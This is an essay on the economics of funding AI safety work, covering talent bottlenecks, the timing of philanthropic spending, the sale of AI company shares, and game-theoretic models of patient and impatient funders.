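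A government might fund AI safety and still leave large gaps. It could pay generously for tests of whether models help hackers but refuse to fund research that embarrasses a favoured company or criticises the government's own use of AI. A foundation could fund both, although it also has preferences and a reputation to protect. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that the coming wave of private money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and that smaller donors should quickly fund projects the largest ones will neglect.

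Private funders are also free to make large mistakes. In 2017, Coefficient Giving gave $30 million to OpenAI, hoping to influence how it handled safety. A reader of the post on grantmakers thought the grant looked fairly terrible in hindsight. Others could defend it, but no voter or legislator had a say. This freedom is therefore most useful for small bets that a government wouldn't make, where a bad choice does little harm.

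### When money outruns people

How much new money a field can use well depends on its scarcest resource. Suppose a laboratory has enough money and computing power for 40 new researchers but enough supervisors for only ten. The other 30 would get little guidance, and some would spend a year on a problem that an experienced colleague could have recognized as hopeless. More money would help only if it went towards finding supervisors, who may all be busy elsewhere.

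Funding also raises pay when it grows faster than the number of workers. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is *e* and a funder multiplies the wage budget by *B*, the number of workers is multiplied by *B* raised to the power *e*/(1 + *e*). If *e* were 0.25 for senior interpretability researchers this year, doubling the budget would raise their number by about 15% and their pay by about 74%. Over ten years, people have time to train, so *e* might be 4. The same doubling would then raise their number by about 74% and their pay by about 15%.

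The NIH tested something close to this when Congress doubled its budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 76% increase after inflation. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that laboratories took on many more postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs), but the number of scientists leading their own projects barely changed. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad, which shows that a rich country can avoid some training delays by recruiting people trained elsewhere.

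Growth in the NIH budget then slowed to 3% in 2004 and zero in 2007, when its purchasing power was 6.6% lower than in 2004. Meanwhile, scientists trained during the boom were looking for grants of their own. Between 2003 and 2006, applications from people seeking their first major NIH grant rose from 8,377 to 9,399, while awards to them fell from 1,720 to 1,384, cutting their success rate from 20.5% to 14.7%. Experienced scientists also found grants harder to win, but they already had established careers and still succeeded more often.

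Freeman and Van Reenen struggled to find clear evidence that the doubling had increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate. But papers are a crude measure, and no one knows how many papers scientists would have published without the extra money. The doubling may still have paid for better work, though the harm to young researchers is easier to see.

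Their explanation starts with a simple equation for the number of working scientists:

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁

Here *K*ₜ is the number of scientists this year, *I*ₜ is the number who join and *δ* is the share who leave each year. Suppose a safety field has 1,000 researchers, loses 5% a year and wants to reach 1,500. If it does this in one year, it needs 550 recruits. The next year it needs only 75 to stay at 1,500, so most of its training capacity goes unused. If it instead adds 100 researchers a year for five years, it needs between 150 and 170 recruits in each of those years and 75 a year after that.

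Growing quickly also causes disruption, because existing staff have to interview, train and find space for the newcomers. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that this disruption rises faster than the number of people added. If it rises with the square of that number, adding 500 people at once causes five times as much disruption as adding 100 a year for five years. They therefore recommend steady growth towards a target and temporary "bridge funding" to protect laboratories from sudden cuts.

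This argument supports steady public funding for AI safety over a rush followed by a cut. A foundation could also hold money in reserve to keep good teams together when a public surge ends. But the model assumes that a scientist is about as useful in year five as in year one. If the most important decisions about AI come in the next two years, growing too fast might be worth the waste.

### What takes longest to build

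AI safety has grown quickly without a surge in public funding on the scale of the NIH's. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, which is growth of about 40% a year. About 600 of them did technical work. The true number may be higher, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker thinks McAleese missed some staff at AI companies and universities.

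Training programmes can now produce junior researchers at a similar pace. MATS, the mentoring programme that Coefficient Giving supports, plans to take more than 100 fellows at least three times a year, according to MATS's *Program Talent Manager*. Each group will need more than 50 mentors, or about one for every twelve technical staff in McAleese's count, and other programmes need mentors too. Doubling the number of fellows would therefore be much harder than doubling the money for their stipends.

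The table sorts the main inputs by how long they might take to add. The times are rough estimates, and a funder could shorten some of them by hiring people or buying equipment from elsewhere.

| Input | Time to add | Main cause of delay | Help from AI agents by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for an existing team | Days to months | Reviewing the request | Little |
| Rented computing power | Days to weeks | Price and availability | None |
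| A new test or monitoring tool | Weeks to months | Programming and experiments | Large |
| A junior researcher | Six months to two years | Supervision | Mixed |
| A skilled grantmaker | One to two years | Experience and management | Little |
| A testing institute that companies trust | One to several years | Staff, security and legal agreements | Little |
| A dedicated data centre | Two years or more | Construction and electricity | Little |
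| A senior researcher who can lead a team | Five years or more | Practice on real projects | Little |

Governments have an advantage with some of the slowest items because they can build secure computing facilities, grant security clearances and pass laws that give testers access to models. The Genesis Mission moved quickly partly because the Energy Department already had 17 national laboratories with supercomputers and staff. Most of the money went to institutions that earlier governments had funded for decades. Sixteen of the laboratories joined the projects selected in July. Universities will lead 168 of the 278 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

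Public institutions can also lose the trust they have built when a director leaves. Chris Fall, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resigned in July 2026 after only three months, AIP reports. A new director may need months to win the trust of staff and AI companies, and extra money might do little good until then.

Foundations are better placed to start by funding people. They can pay for a student's training, support a researcher between jobs through a university or charity, or help a founder set up a small institute before any agency has a budget for it. These investments are cheap compared with a data centre, but they take time. They could be very valuable if public funding later surges, because an agency with $300 million to spend will find it much easier to expand ten good teams than to create them.

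### What AI agents could speed up by late 2026

AI agents can ease some of these shortages because a funder can buy their labour almost immediately. A laboratory that rents twice as much computing power can run roughly twice as many agents, without waiting for new researchers to finish their training. Google has promised the Genesis Mission $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models. The Department of Energy (2026) has announced more than $800 million in support from outside partners, including Google's pledge, and much of it is not cash.

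By late 2026, AI agents could write most of the code for a safety experiment, run it and try many ways to fix a well-defined fault. As a result, new tests took much less time to build. Agents were much less reliable at deciding which questions mattered or whether a surprising result was correct. People still had to do much of that work, and they had more results to check.

How much time agents save on a whole project depends on what else it involves. Suppose a study takes twelve months, with six for coding and experiments, three for getting access to a company's model and three for experts to check the findings. If agents do the coding and experiments six times as fast, in one month, the study still takes seven months, which is less than twice as fast overall. To save more time, a funder would have to arrange access in advance and pay for more experts to check the findings.

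Coefficient Giving was still short of grantmakers in May 2026, even though AI agents can read a thousand proposals in an afternoon. Its staff said that much of the work was finding founders, advising them and developing a strategy, which depends on trust and personal contacts. AI had probably made some reviewing harder. One critic of the field's hiring practices accepted that most job applications employers received were low-quality AI text from people with no knowledge of the field.

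AI agents have had a mixed effect on the training of new researchers. A junior researcher can now build in days an experiment that might once have taken months, and so can learn from more experiments. But employers need beginners less for simple programming and increasingly want people who can direct agents and spot their errors. Beginners used to develop some of that judgement by doing the simple work. The field may therefore need fewer juniors and become even more dependent on its senior staff.

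These limits may not last. The Coefficient Giving post says that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to automate all AI research within a year or two. If they are right, a five-year training programme that starts now will finish too late to matter much, and a donor might prefer to save money to buy AI labour later. A government could borrow the money when it needs it. Both would still depend on the AI companies, which own the best models and might want all their computing power for themselves during an intelligence explosion. A funder that plans to buy a large amount of AI labour in an emergency should try to sign a contract beforehand.

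## When a philanthropist should spend on AI safety

Suppose a donor has $1 billion for AI safety and no government will ever fund this work. The donor can give the money away this year, or invest it and give away a larger sum later. Most donors would do some of both, so they have to decide whether to give away or invest the last dollar.

### The condition for spending now

A donor should keep spending now until the next dollar would do more good if invested and spent later. If a dollar would grow to $3 by 2031, the donor should spend it this year only if it does at least as much good now as $3 would do in 2031. The first grants usually pass this test easily because they go to the best projects. Later grants go to weaker projects, and eventually saving becomes the better choice.

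For a choice between two dates, the condition is:

*f*′(*x*) = *p* × *R* × *g*′(*R*(*W* − *x*))

Here *W* is the donor's fortune, *x* is the amount spent now, *R* is what each invested dollar grows to, and *p* is the chance that money can still make a difference at the later date. The last dollar spent now does *f*′ of good, and the last dollar spent later does *g*′.

How much to spend now depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar falls as spending rises. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 23%. The table gives the share of the fortune to spend now, applying that guess to both dates and assuming that a dollar buys the same amount of work at each.

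| Each invested dollar grows to | If money will certainly still matter later | If there is a 50% chance it will come too late |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 73% |
| $10 | 27% | 50% |
| $100 | 12% | 27% |

A 50% chance that the money will come too late to matter cancels out a tenfold return. High returns also matter less than they seem to, because a donor with ten times as much money has to spend the extra on weaker projects. If every doubling of spending did the same amount of good, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion, the return would not affect how much a donor should spend now. A donor who was sure that money would still matter later would spend half now, whether the rest grew tenfold or a hundredfold.

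A donor who waits may also know more later. Suppose a donor thinks that $1 for interpretability research today is worth $1.50 for the same research next year. The donor should then wait only if investments will earn more than 50%. But if there is also a one-in-four chance of finding something twice as good by then, a dollar next year is worth 1.25 times as much on average, and investments need to earn only more than 20%. This benefit of waiting shrinks if the donor would learn mainly from the results of grants, because somebody has to make those grants first.

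When a philanthropist should spend depends partly on other donors, because they are choosing from the same projects. If other donors fund the best projects by 2031, a philanthropist who waits until then will have to choose from less valuable ones.

Sometimes even the last dollar of a fortune would do more good if given now than later. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, the philosopher Will MacAskill points out that a strong argument for giving now may also be one for borrowing to give, at least when interest rates are low. He says this sounds fanatical for a private donor, though people accept it when governments do it. Borrowing is less strange for someone with $10 million of shares that they can't sell until next spring, if their share agreement allows such a loan.

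### Cook and Corlouer's model

Researchers have tried to calculate the best rate of spending before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a fairly simple early model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors choose once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. The best rate peaked at 3% of capital a year if there was an even chance of AGI by about 2050, and was 5% for the first decade if there was an even chance within ten years.

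These rates are low partly because the donors in the model also want money left over to spend after AGI arrives safely. In an earlier draft, where leftover money had no value, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, and in some cases everything.

Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model in October 2022. In it, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, and leftover money again has no value. The funder can pay for research or for influence over how others develop AGI, for example by getting a policy passed. By default, research loses about 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in less than three years. Competition from other groups also makes influence more expensive.

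Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most when the world is moderately prepared and adds little when it is barely prepared or already well prepared. A computer searches for the spending plan with the best chance of success, averaged over possible AGI arrival dates.

Under the best plans, the funder spent between 5% and 35% of its capital each year in the 2020s. AI safety donors at the time were spending at most 3%. The best rate was highest if safety was hard and AGI was likely by 2030. It was about 12% if safety was moderately difficult and AGI was likely by 2040. In that second case, following the best plan instead of spending 4% every year raised the chance of success by about 15% in relative terms. If safety was hard and AGI wasn't expected until 2050, the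 improvement was under 2%, so the timing of spending hardly mattered.

Because the curve is S-shaped, a funder with a tenth as much money should save a larger share of it. Spending it immediately would leave the world on the flat early part of the curve. A funder with ten times as much can reach the steep part immediately and should spend faster.

Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. Being able to spend 10% of the money in the last six months improved the result by 36%, and being able to spend 20% in the last year improved it by 56%. In this model, the best plans kept a modest reserve for the final months but spent faster before the alarm than they did when there was no alarm.

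Several of Cook and Corlouer's inputs soon went out of date. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted in effective altruist fortunes belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed the following month. They assumed $4 billion was available for AI risk, but Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than a quarter of that in 2026. They assumed the money would grow by 20% a year at first, but the Anthropic founders' pledge tripled in value between March and November 2026. They also used a forecast with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, while many AI company employees now expect fully automated AI research long before then.

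Shorter timelines, more money and faster growth would all raise the best rate of spending in this model. But the model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". The model also treats all growth as interest on existing money, so it can't account for a large new group of donors. Early experiments with adding new funders made the two researchers doubt that new funders would change the results much, but they ran those experiments before donors pledged $112 billion of Anthropic shares.

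### The case for waiting until the intelligence explosion

Donors have much more reason to save if their money can still do good after AGI arrives. MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, start from this point in a July 2026 podcast discussion. They argue that AGI isn't a deadline for spending and that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* describes this as early-stage research.

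MacAskill and Davidson think that a donor who takes advanced AI seriously should expect their investments to grow 10 to 100 times, because stock prices don't yet reflect its effects. They also expect each dollar to buy more, because charities could rent AI systems to do research instead of finding, hiring and managing people. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains for a while. The money could speed up work on interpretability, computer security and defences against engineered diseases, as well as neglected subjects such as population ethics.

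The top of that range of returns is hard to believe. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so a hundredfold rise would take it to $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. For that to happen, the economy would have to become vastly larger, and governments would have to let shareholders keep the gains. A tenfold rise is easier to imagine, but investors would have to be greatly undervaluing the shares, even though many are already betting on AI.

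High returns alone also don't justify saving nearly everything. MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might want to give away only 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Under the table's assumptions, even a guaranteed hundredfold return would justify spending 12% now. Spending only 5% would make sense if each later dollar also bought about ten times as much useful work as a dollar does today. With a tenfold return, it would have to buy nearly a hundred times as much. The argument for saving nearly everything therefore depends at least as much on cheap AI labour as on share prices.

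Cheap AI labour poses a particular problem in AI safety because a donor needs a way to tell whether the AI researchers are doing honest work. Someone has to develop reliable ways to check them before it is safe to spend billions on their research. MacAskill's earlier *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports this point, arguing that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems and should start preparing now.

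He also worries that large-scale philanthropy may depend on learning from a sequence of real-world events, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. A foundation may have to watch a new inspection scheme for a year to learn whether it changes how AI companies behave. If the intelligence explosion lasts only a year, the foundation will have spent its money before it finds out.

When to spend also depends on what the donor hopes to achieve. MacAskill thinks that, even if humanity survives, some possible futures are enormously better than others, so steering towards the best ones may be worth more than preventing extinction. Carol N made this point in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) when a reader asked about a much harsher critic, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks the saved money will arrive either after humanity has lost or when safety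 is going well and has plenty of funding. His objection is strong if the donor mainly wants to stop an AI system from escaping human control in 2028, but weaker if the donor wants to influence how people share the wealth that AI creates in 2032.

Even MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $50,000 can give it all to one good project, but a foundation with $10 billion would run out of good uses for its money if it tried to give it all away now.

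### When other donors get rich too

In an August 2026 essay on the blog of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, Carol N argues that a large donor should give away 30% to 50% of their budget by the end of 2029. For a donor with $10 billion, that means $3 billion to $5 billion, compared with $500 million under MacAskill's draft figure of 5%. Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety commitments for 2026 alone equal about 5% of the roughly $21 billion held by Good Ventures and Dustin Moskovitz. Some of the committed money comes from other donors, and the $21 billion also has to support other causes, but this pace is still far faster than MacAskill's 5% over more than three years.

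Manifund's main argument is that other donors will get richer too. Suppose a donor gives $1 billion this year and provides half of all the funding. If the donor waits, the $1 billion might grow to $10 billion. But Manifund assumes that other people with AI shares will soon be giving $100 billion a year, and that their fortunes will also grow tenfold. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of a trillion-dollar total.

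In this example, growth doesn't change the donor's share of the funding, because it multiplies everyone's money by ten. The share falls because other donors become able to give. Waiting therefore looks bad even if AI stocks do extremely well, provided the new donors also hold them and want to fund the same work.

The figure of $100 billion a year is probably much too high for AI safety. CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* reports that Nan Ransohoff estimated all new giving from AI wealth, not just giving to AI safety, at $37 billion to $100 billion a year. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, thought $40 billion a year was a reasonable rough figure, assuming $400 billion of assets and a 10% annual payout, but he stressed that the true figure could be very different. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied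 that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $400 billion would produce about $5 billion a year.

The next table tests Manifund's argument with smaller sums. It assumes that a tenth of the new giving goes to AI safety, which would be $4 billion a year on Berger's estimate and $0.5 billion on Reich's rate, and that other existing donors give $1 billion a year. A donor who gives $1 billion now provides 50% of the total. The table shows the donor's share if they wait for the $1 billion to grow to $10 billion.

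| New AI safety giving a year, at today's share prices | If everyone's fortune grows tenfold | If only this donor's fortune does |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (Manifund's example) | 1% | 9% |
| $4 billion | 17% | 67% |
| $0.5 billion | 40% | 87% |

If everyone's fortune grows equally, waiting always reduces the donor's share, though only slightly with $0.5 billion of new money. Waiting increases the share only if the donor's investments do much better than other people's. With $4 billion of new money, for example, the donor's fortune would have to grow tenfold while other fortunes at most doubled.

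Most philanthropists who save their money to spend later seem unlikely to grow it faster than other AI safety donors. The OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic founders will become far richer if their companies do well, and a foundation with ordinary investments would fall far behind them. Some Anthropic employees will sell shares when they can and buy safer investments, which would slow the growth of their fortunes. But to gain on these donors, a philanthropist would need to keep AI shares while most of the others sold, and the largest holders are the least likely to sell quickly.

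Manifund's premise about growth therefore holds up fairly well, but its measure of impact counts against waiting more than it needs to. Measuring impact by a donor's share of total funding assumes that each doubling of funding does the same amount of good. If the value of extra money falls more slowly as funding grows, as in Cook and Corlouer's estimate for research, a dollar that grew tenfold along with everyone else's would do about twice as much good later as it would now. New donors would cancel that advantage if they added more than about $3 billion a year at today's share prices. They might well add that much, since it is less than a tenth of the $40 billion estimate.

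The new money may also leave some kinds of work unfunded. Employees of an AI company might be reluctant to pay for research that criticises their employer, or for philosophical work whose value is hard to show. A donor who expects such gaps has more reason to save than one who plans to support the same well-known institutes as everyone else.

Berger thinks donors who already have cash should try to spend it faster, because the best projects that need money today may have plenty once the new donors arrive. Coefficient Giving is doing this itself. It also funds Asterisk, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

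### Selling AI company shares early

Most future AI safety donors hold shares rather than cash, so they have to decide when to sell as well as when to give. They can sell before they are ready to give. For example, a donor who sells in 2027 can keep the money in government bonds and donate it in 2030.

The usual reason to keep the shares is that they might rise a great deal. But they will rise and fall with the fortunes of most other AI safety donors, so they will be worth most when the field has plenty of money. Suppose the field has $10 billion, all in AI shares, which are equally likely to triple or to lose 75% of their value. On average, $1 million of shares would grow to $1.625 million.

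If a donor's $1 million in shares triples, the donor has $3 million of the field's $30 billion. If the shares fall, the donor has $250,000 of the field's $2.5 billion. Either way, the donor has 0.01% of the field's money. A donor who sold the shares and kept $1 million in cash would have about 0.003% after a rise and 0.04% after a fall, an average of about 0.022%. By Manifund's measure, the cash does about twice as much good, even though the shares are expected to make more money.

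But a boom in AI shares may come from faster AI progress, which would make safety work more urgent. In this example, keeping the shares is the better choice only if a given fraction of the field's money would do more than 4.5 times as much good after a rise as after a fall. Some donors will believe it would, especially if they think a fall in share prices would mean that dangerous AI was decades away. Others will remember that a crash could follow an AI disaster, when safety funding would be badly needed.

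An employee has another reason to sell some of their shares. Someone whose salary, savings and future donations all depend on one company may find it harder to fund its critics or to notice when it is behaving badly.

American tax law often makes it better to donate shares than to sell them and donate the proceeds because, as Berger notes, people can donate shares that have risen in value without paying capital gains tax. An employee who sells $1 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing might keep only $700,000 after tax at a combined rate of 30%. If the employee donates the shares instead, the charity could sell them and use the whole $1 million.

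### Spending now so that later money works better

MacAskill wants large donors to keep giving. He thinks there are good opportunities now for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For all but the largest donors, that is more than the 5% figure suggests. Coefficient Giving committed about that much in one month of 2026, so AI safety donors may already be spending more than he had in mind.

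He also says that the best use of money may often be to prepare to give more, and more effectively, when the crucial time comes. Suppose a donor spends $1 million to find and train a grantmaker, who then makes $30 million of grants 10% better. That improvement is worth as much as another $3 million of grants, and it doesn't depend on the stock market rising.

Carol N agrees but thinks ordinary giving already does much of this preparation. A grant to a young institute pays for this year's research and gives the institute time to build trust and find out which projects work. The donor can then see the results before making a larger grant. A donor who waits can't make up for this lost time by spending more later. On this view, a large part of the 30% to 50% would count as preparation, so the two sides disagree less than it seems from their percentages.

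They would still disagree about some grants. A one-off safety test of a single model does little to help later donors, and not all large expenses count as preparation. Manifund suggests elections as an obvious place to spend more now, since it expects total spending on the 2026 American elections to be $20 billion and wise leaders would be valuable during an intelligence explosion, but recent experience is discouraging.

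In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a 2026 Democratic primary in New York in which rival AI groups spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety. Bores lost to the original favourite despite about $19 million in support. Leicht thinks other politicians also learned from the fight to avoid the subject of AI. Spending more on the same campaign would probably have led its opponents to spend more too.

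Leicht expects the same trouble on a larger scale when AI company employees sell their shares. Washington has only a few AI safety groups that can take large political donations, and they mostly follow similar strategies. New donors could give heavily to those groups and provoke a backlash, or give up on donating. A wider range of groups would give them better choices, including ones that appeal to conservatives or to politicians who are friendly to the technology industry. But a new group needs experienced staff, a reputation and time to test its messages, so he thinks people must start building them before the new money arrives.

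Leicht suggests that existing foundations use their cash to find founders and pay for the first staff. Employees who can't yet sell their shares could announce what they intend to support, so founders know their work will have funding later. A founder could then spend the winter hiring and building a reputation, and be ready for larger donations by the time the employees can sell.

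## How a patient and an impatient funder divide the years between them

A donor who plans around other funders has to consider that they may be doing the same. Cook and Corlouer avoided this problem by assuming that a single funder controls all the money. In a comment on their model, Cook says he doesn't know whether AI safety is close enough to having "only one big actor" for this approach to be a good guide. Trammell, an Oxford economist, studies a case in which two funders pay for the same thing and watch each other's spending, but one is more patient than the other.

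### Why the funders take turns

In Trammell's model, each funder has a fixed fortune and will eventually spend all of it on one public good. A dollar does the same good whoever spends it, and each extra dollar in a given year does less good than the one before. Both funders earn the same return on unspent money. They differ only in how rich they are and how heavily they discount the future.

The arithmetic is simplest if every doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of good, which economists call logarithmic utility. A funder acting alone should then spend a share of its remaining money each year equal to its discount rate, so one that discounts at 10% spends 10% of what it has left, and one that discounts at 2% spends 2%. Investment returns don't change these shares or the dates that follow from them, so we can ignore returns and treat every sum as today's money.

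Suppose the impatient funder has $4 billion and discounts at 10%, while the patient funder has $1 billion and discounts at 2%. If each acted as though it were alone, they would begin by spending $400 million and $20 million a year. The patient funder's $20 million would add only 5% to the impatient funder's spending. Forty years later, the impatient funder would be spending only about $7 million a year, and an extra $20 million would nearly quadruple the total. The patient funder therefore does better by saving at first. Once it does, the impatient funder has less reason to put money aside for the distant future and spends faster, which gives the patient funder even more reason to wait.

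The two funders stop adjusting their spending when it no longer overlaps. The impatient funder pays for everything up to a switching date, and the patient funder pays for everything after it.

Even a tiny difference in patience is enough to make the two funders spend in entirely different years. If two equally rich foundations discounted at 3% and 3.1%, the more patient one would spend nothing for over 20 years. If they discounted at exactly the same rate, they could share each year's costs however they liked. Real foundations won't divide the years this neatly, if only because no board knows its discount rate to a tenth of a percentage point.

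Some donors come close to the patient funder's role. The charity Founders Pledge runs the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which gives away less than 1% of its money each year, mainly to gain experience of making grants, according to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge*. One grant went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on British policy towards extreme risks from AI and biotechnology.

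### When the switch comes

Suppose first that both funders fix their whole plans at the start and neither can react to the other. With logarithmic utility, the number of years until the switch is:

*T* = ln(1 + *B*ₕ*d*ₕ / (*B*ₗ*d*ₗ)) / *d*ₕ

The impatient funder has budget *B*ₕ and a high discount rate *d*ₕ, while the patient funder has budget *B*ₗ and a low discount rate *d*ₗ. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the fraction is 4 × 10% divided by 1 × 2%, which is 20. The logarithm of 21 is about 3.04, and dividing by 10% gives 30.4 years.

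The impatient funder starts by spending $420 million a year, a little more than it would spend alone, because it doesn't need to save for anything after year 30. Its spending falls to $20 million a year by the switch. The patient funder then starts spending $20 million a year, 2% of its untouched $1 billion, so total spending doesn't change suddenly.

The impatient funder can do better if the patient funder has to react to its spending. Suppose the impatient funder spends a little faster and runs out in year 23. The patient funder might have preferred to wait until year 30, but leaving the field with no money for seven years would be worse than starting early. The impatient funder would have spent about $220 million over those seven years. Because it knows the patient funder will step in, it can spend that money sooner and leave the patient funder to cover the gap with about $140 million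 of its own.

To find the new date, multiply the fraction by exp(*d*ₗ/*d*ₕ − 1), which is always less than 1:

*T* = ln(1 + exp(*d*ₗ/*d*ₕ − 1) × *B*ₕ*d*ₕ / (*B*ₗ*d*ₗ)) / *d*ₕ

In the example, the multiplier is about 0.45. It reduces the fraction from 20 to about 9 and brings the switch forward to 23.0 years. Spending then drops at once from about $45 million a year to $20 million. The impatient funder dislikes that drop too, which is why it doesn't run out of money sooner. Its moving first benefits it about as much as a 2% rise in total spending every year would, and harms the patient funder about as much as a cut of nearly 10%.

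Trammell shows that the funders divide the years at the same date even if neither announces that it is going first and both can watch each other and change their plans at any time. The impatient funder has the advantage because it can credibly run out of money, and the patient funder can't credibly threaten to leave the field with nothing.

Twenty-three years is a long time in AI. If the discount rates are 50% and 10%, with the same budgets, the fraction is still 20 but everything happens five times as fast. The switch comes after 6.1 years if both funders fix their plans at the start and after 4.6 years if the impatient funder moves first.

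The impatient funder might also ignore the patient one, perhaps because it doubts the saved money will ever arrive. It then spends 10% of its remaining money every year, as it would alone. The patient funder waits 27.7 years in the slower example, or 5.5 years in the faster one, and then adds to what the impatient funder is still spending. If the patient funder held more than 80% of all the money, it would start at once. This version may describe a government fairly well, since few ministers plan budgets around what a foundation might do decades later.

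### Plans that both funders would prefer

The two funders could do better than taking turns by agreeing on a joint plan that starts at about $404 million a year and falls gradually to $53 million in year 23 and $11 million in year 50. Compared with taking turns when the impatient funder moves first, the joint plan benefits the impatient funder about as much as 2% more spending every year would, and the patient funder about as much as 3% more. The impatient funder gives up some early spending, the patient funder gives up some in the distant future, and the field avoids the sudden drop in spending.

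Trammell proves that any outcome both funders prefer to taking turns can hold without a contract. Each keeps to the plan as long as the other does, and if either breaks it, they go back to taking turns. The patient funder will be tempted to contribute too little now so that it has more later, so the proof assumes that each funder immediately sees what the other has spent.

A foundation and a ministry could try something similar by funding a laboratory jointly and publishing their contributions each year. But a legislature can't bind its successors, and a new government may be less patient than the one that made the deal. Trammell points out that when the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in 2017, its official guidance on discounting also began to give less weight to the future. An agreement that assumes the partners are equally patient may fail if one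 of them becomes less patient.

### What a payout rule costs the patient funder

A minimum payout, like the 5% a year that American private foundations must spend, forces a patient funder to spend while an impatient one is already paying for the work. Trammell finds that as a patient funder's share of the total money shrinks towards zero, the cost of a payout rule to that funder rises towards its entire budget.

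The table shows the cost of a 5% rule in Trammell's model when the patient funder discounts at 2% and the impatient one at 10%.

| Patient funder's share of all the money | Share of its budget it would give up to escape the rule |
|---|---|
| 100% (no other funder) | 44% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 1% | 99.8% |

A patient funder alone in the field already dislikes the rule, because it wants to spend 2% a year. The second row is the example with $4 billion and $1 billion. In that example, the patient funder's early payments let the impatient funder make its own money last until year 46. The patient funder then becomes the only funder, with just a tenth of its money left. When the patient funder has a 1% share, its early payments add little to the much larger ones, and it has almost nothing left when its payments would matter.

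Limits in the other direction do much less damage. A rule that stops an impatient funder from spending quickly can hurt it, but the loss never comes close to its whole budget, however small its share, because its money still pays for some of the early years it cares about most.

These costs are high because the patient funder cares a good deal about the 2070s. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for more than a third of the same benefit today, while at 10% it counts for less than 1%. Few people fund AI safety with the 2070s in mind. If the impatient funder's discount rate were 50% and the patient funder's were 10%, a 5% payout rule would make the patient funder pay out only about a fifth of its money by year 4.6, when it would otherwise start spending. A foundation saving for the next few years has much less reason to worry about the rule, and the rule doesn't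 apply to donor-advised funds.

Critics of patient giving think such long waits are a mistake with or without a payout rule. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) mostly uses examples about helping the world's poorest people over a century, but two of its objections also apply to AI safety. The first is that governments would probably outlaw foundations that became enormously rich through long saving. The second is that existing foundations could redirect their spending in an emergency, so nobody needs to keep a reserve.

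Trammell replied that the case for patience allows for some risk of confiscation every year and doesn't require waiting exactly a century. It implies that giving later is probably better until patient funders control a large share of the money. Bouchard's point about emergencies is harder to dismiss, but a foundation that pays the salaries at ten AI safety institutes could respond to a warning event only by cutting some of those salaries or finding more money.

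### Which funder is the impatient one

Under its official guidance, the British government would be a patient funder, although elections every few years make it seem an impatient one. Departments discount future benefits at 3.5% a year, but *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) explains that only 0.5 percentage points of that is pure impatience. Another two points reflect the expectation that people will be richer, and the last point covers the risk of catastrophe. Trammell's discount rates measure impatience, so the comparable British figure is 0.5%, or 1.5% with the catastrophe risk. Both are lower than the patient funder's 2% in the example.

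In their independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom recommend a standard discount rate of 3%. They would allow 1.5% for projects, such as pandemic preparation, that do the most good when society is in serious trouble. Work to prevent or contain an AI disaster might qualify for the lower rate.

American guidance on discount rates has changed with the president. The Biden administration replaced the 7% and 3% rates for judging regulations with a single 2% rate in 2023, and the Trump administration brought the older guidance back, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In April 2025, the White House budget director's memorandum *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 guidelines for judging federal programmes.

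Officials use this guidance to compare projects, but it doesn't oblige a legislature to fund them. A parliament that spends almost nothing on AI safety until after a disaster is behaving impatiently, even if its civil servants use a rate of 1.5%.

Philanthropists also differ from one another in patience. Trammell cites a survey of people in the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the early money for AI safety. Of the 377 who answered a question about pure time preference, 44% reported a rate of zero and 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more.

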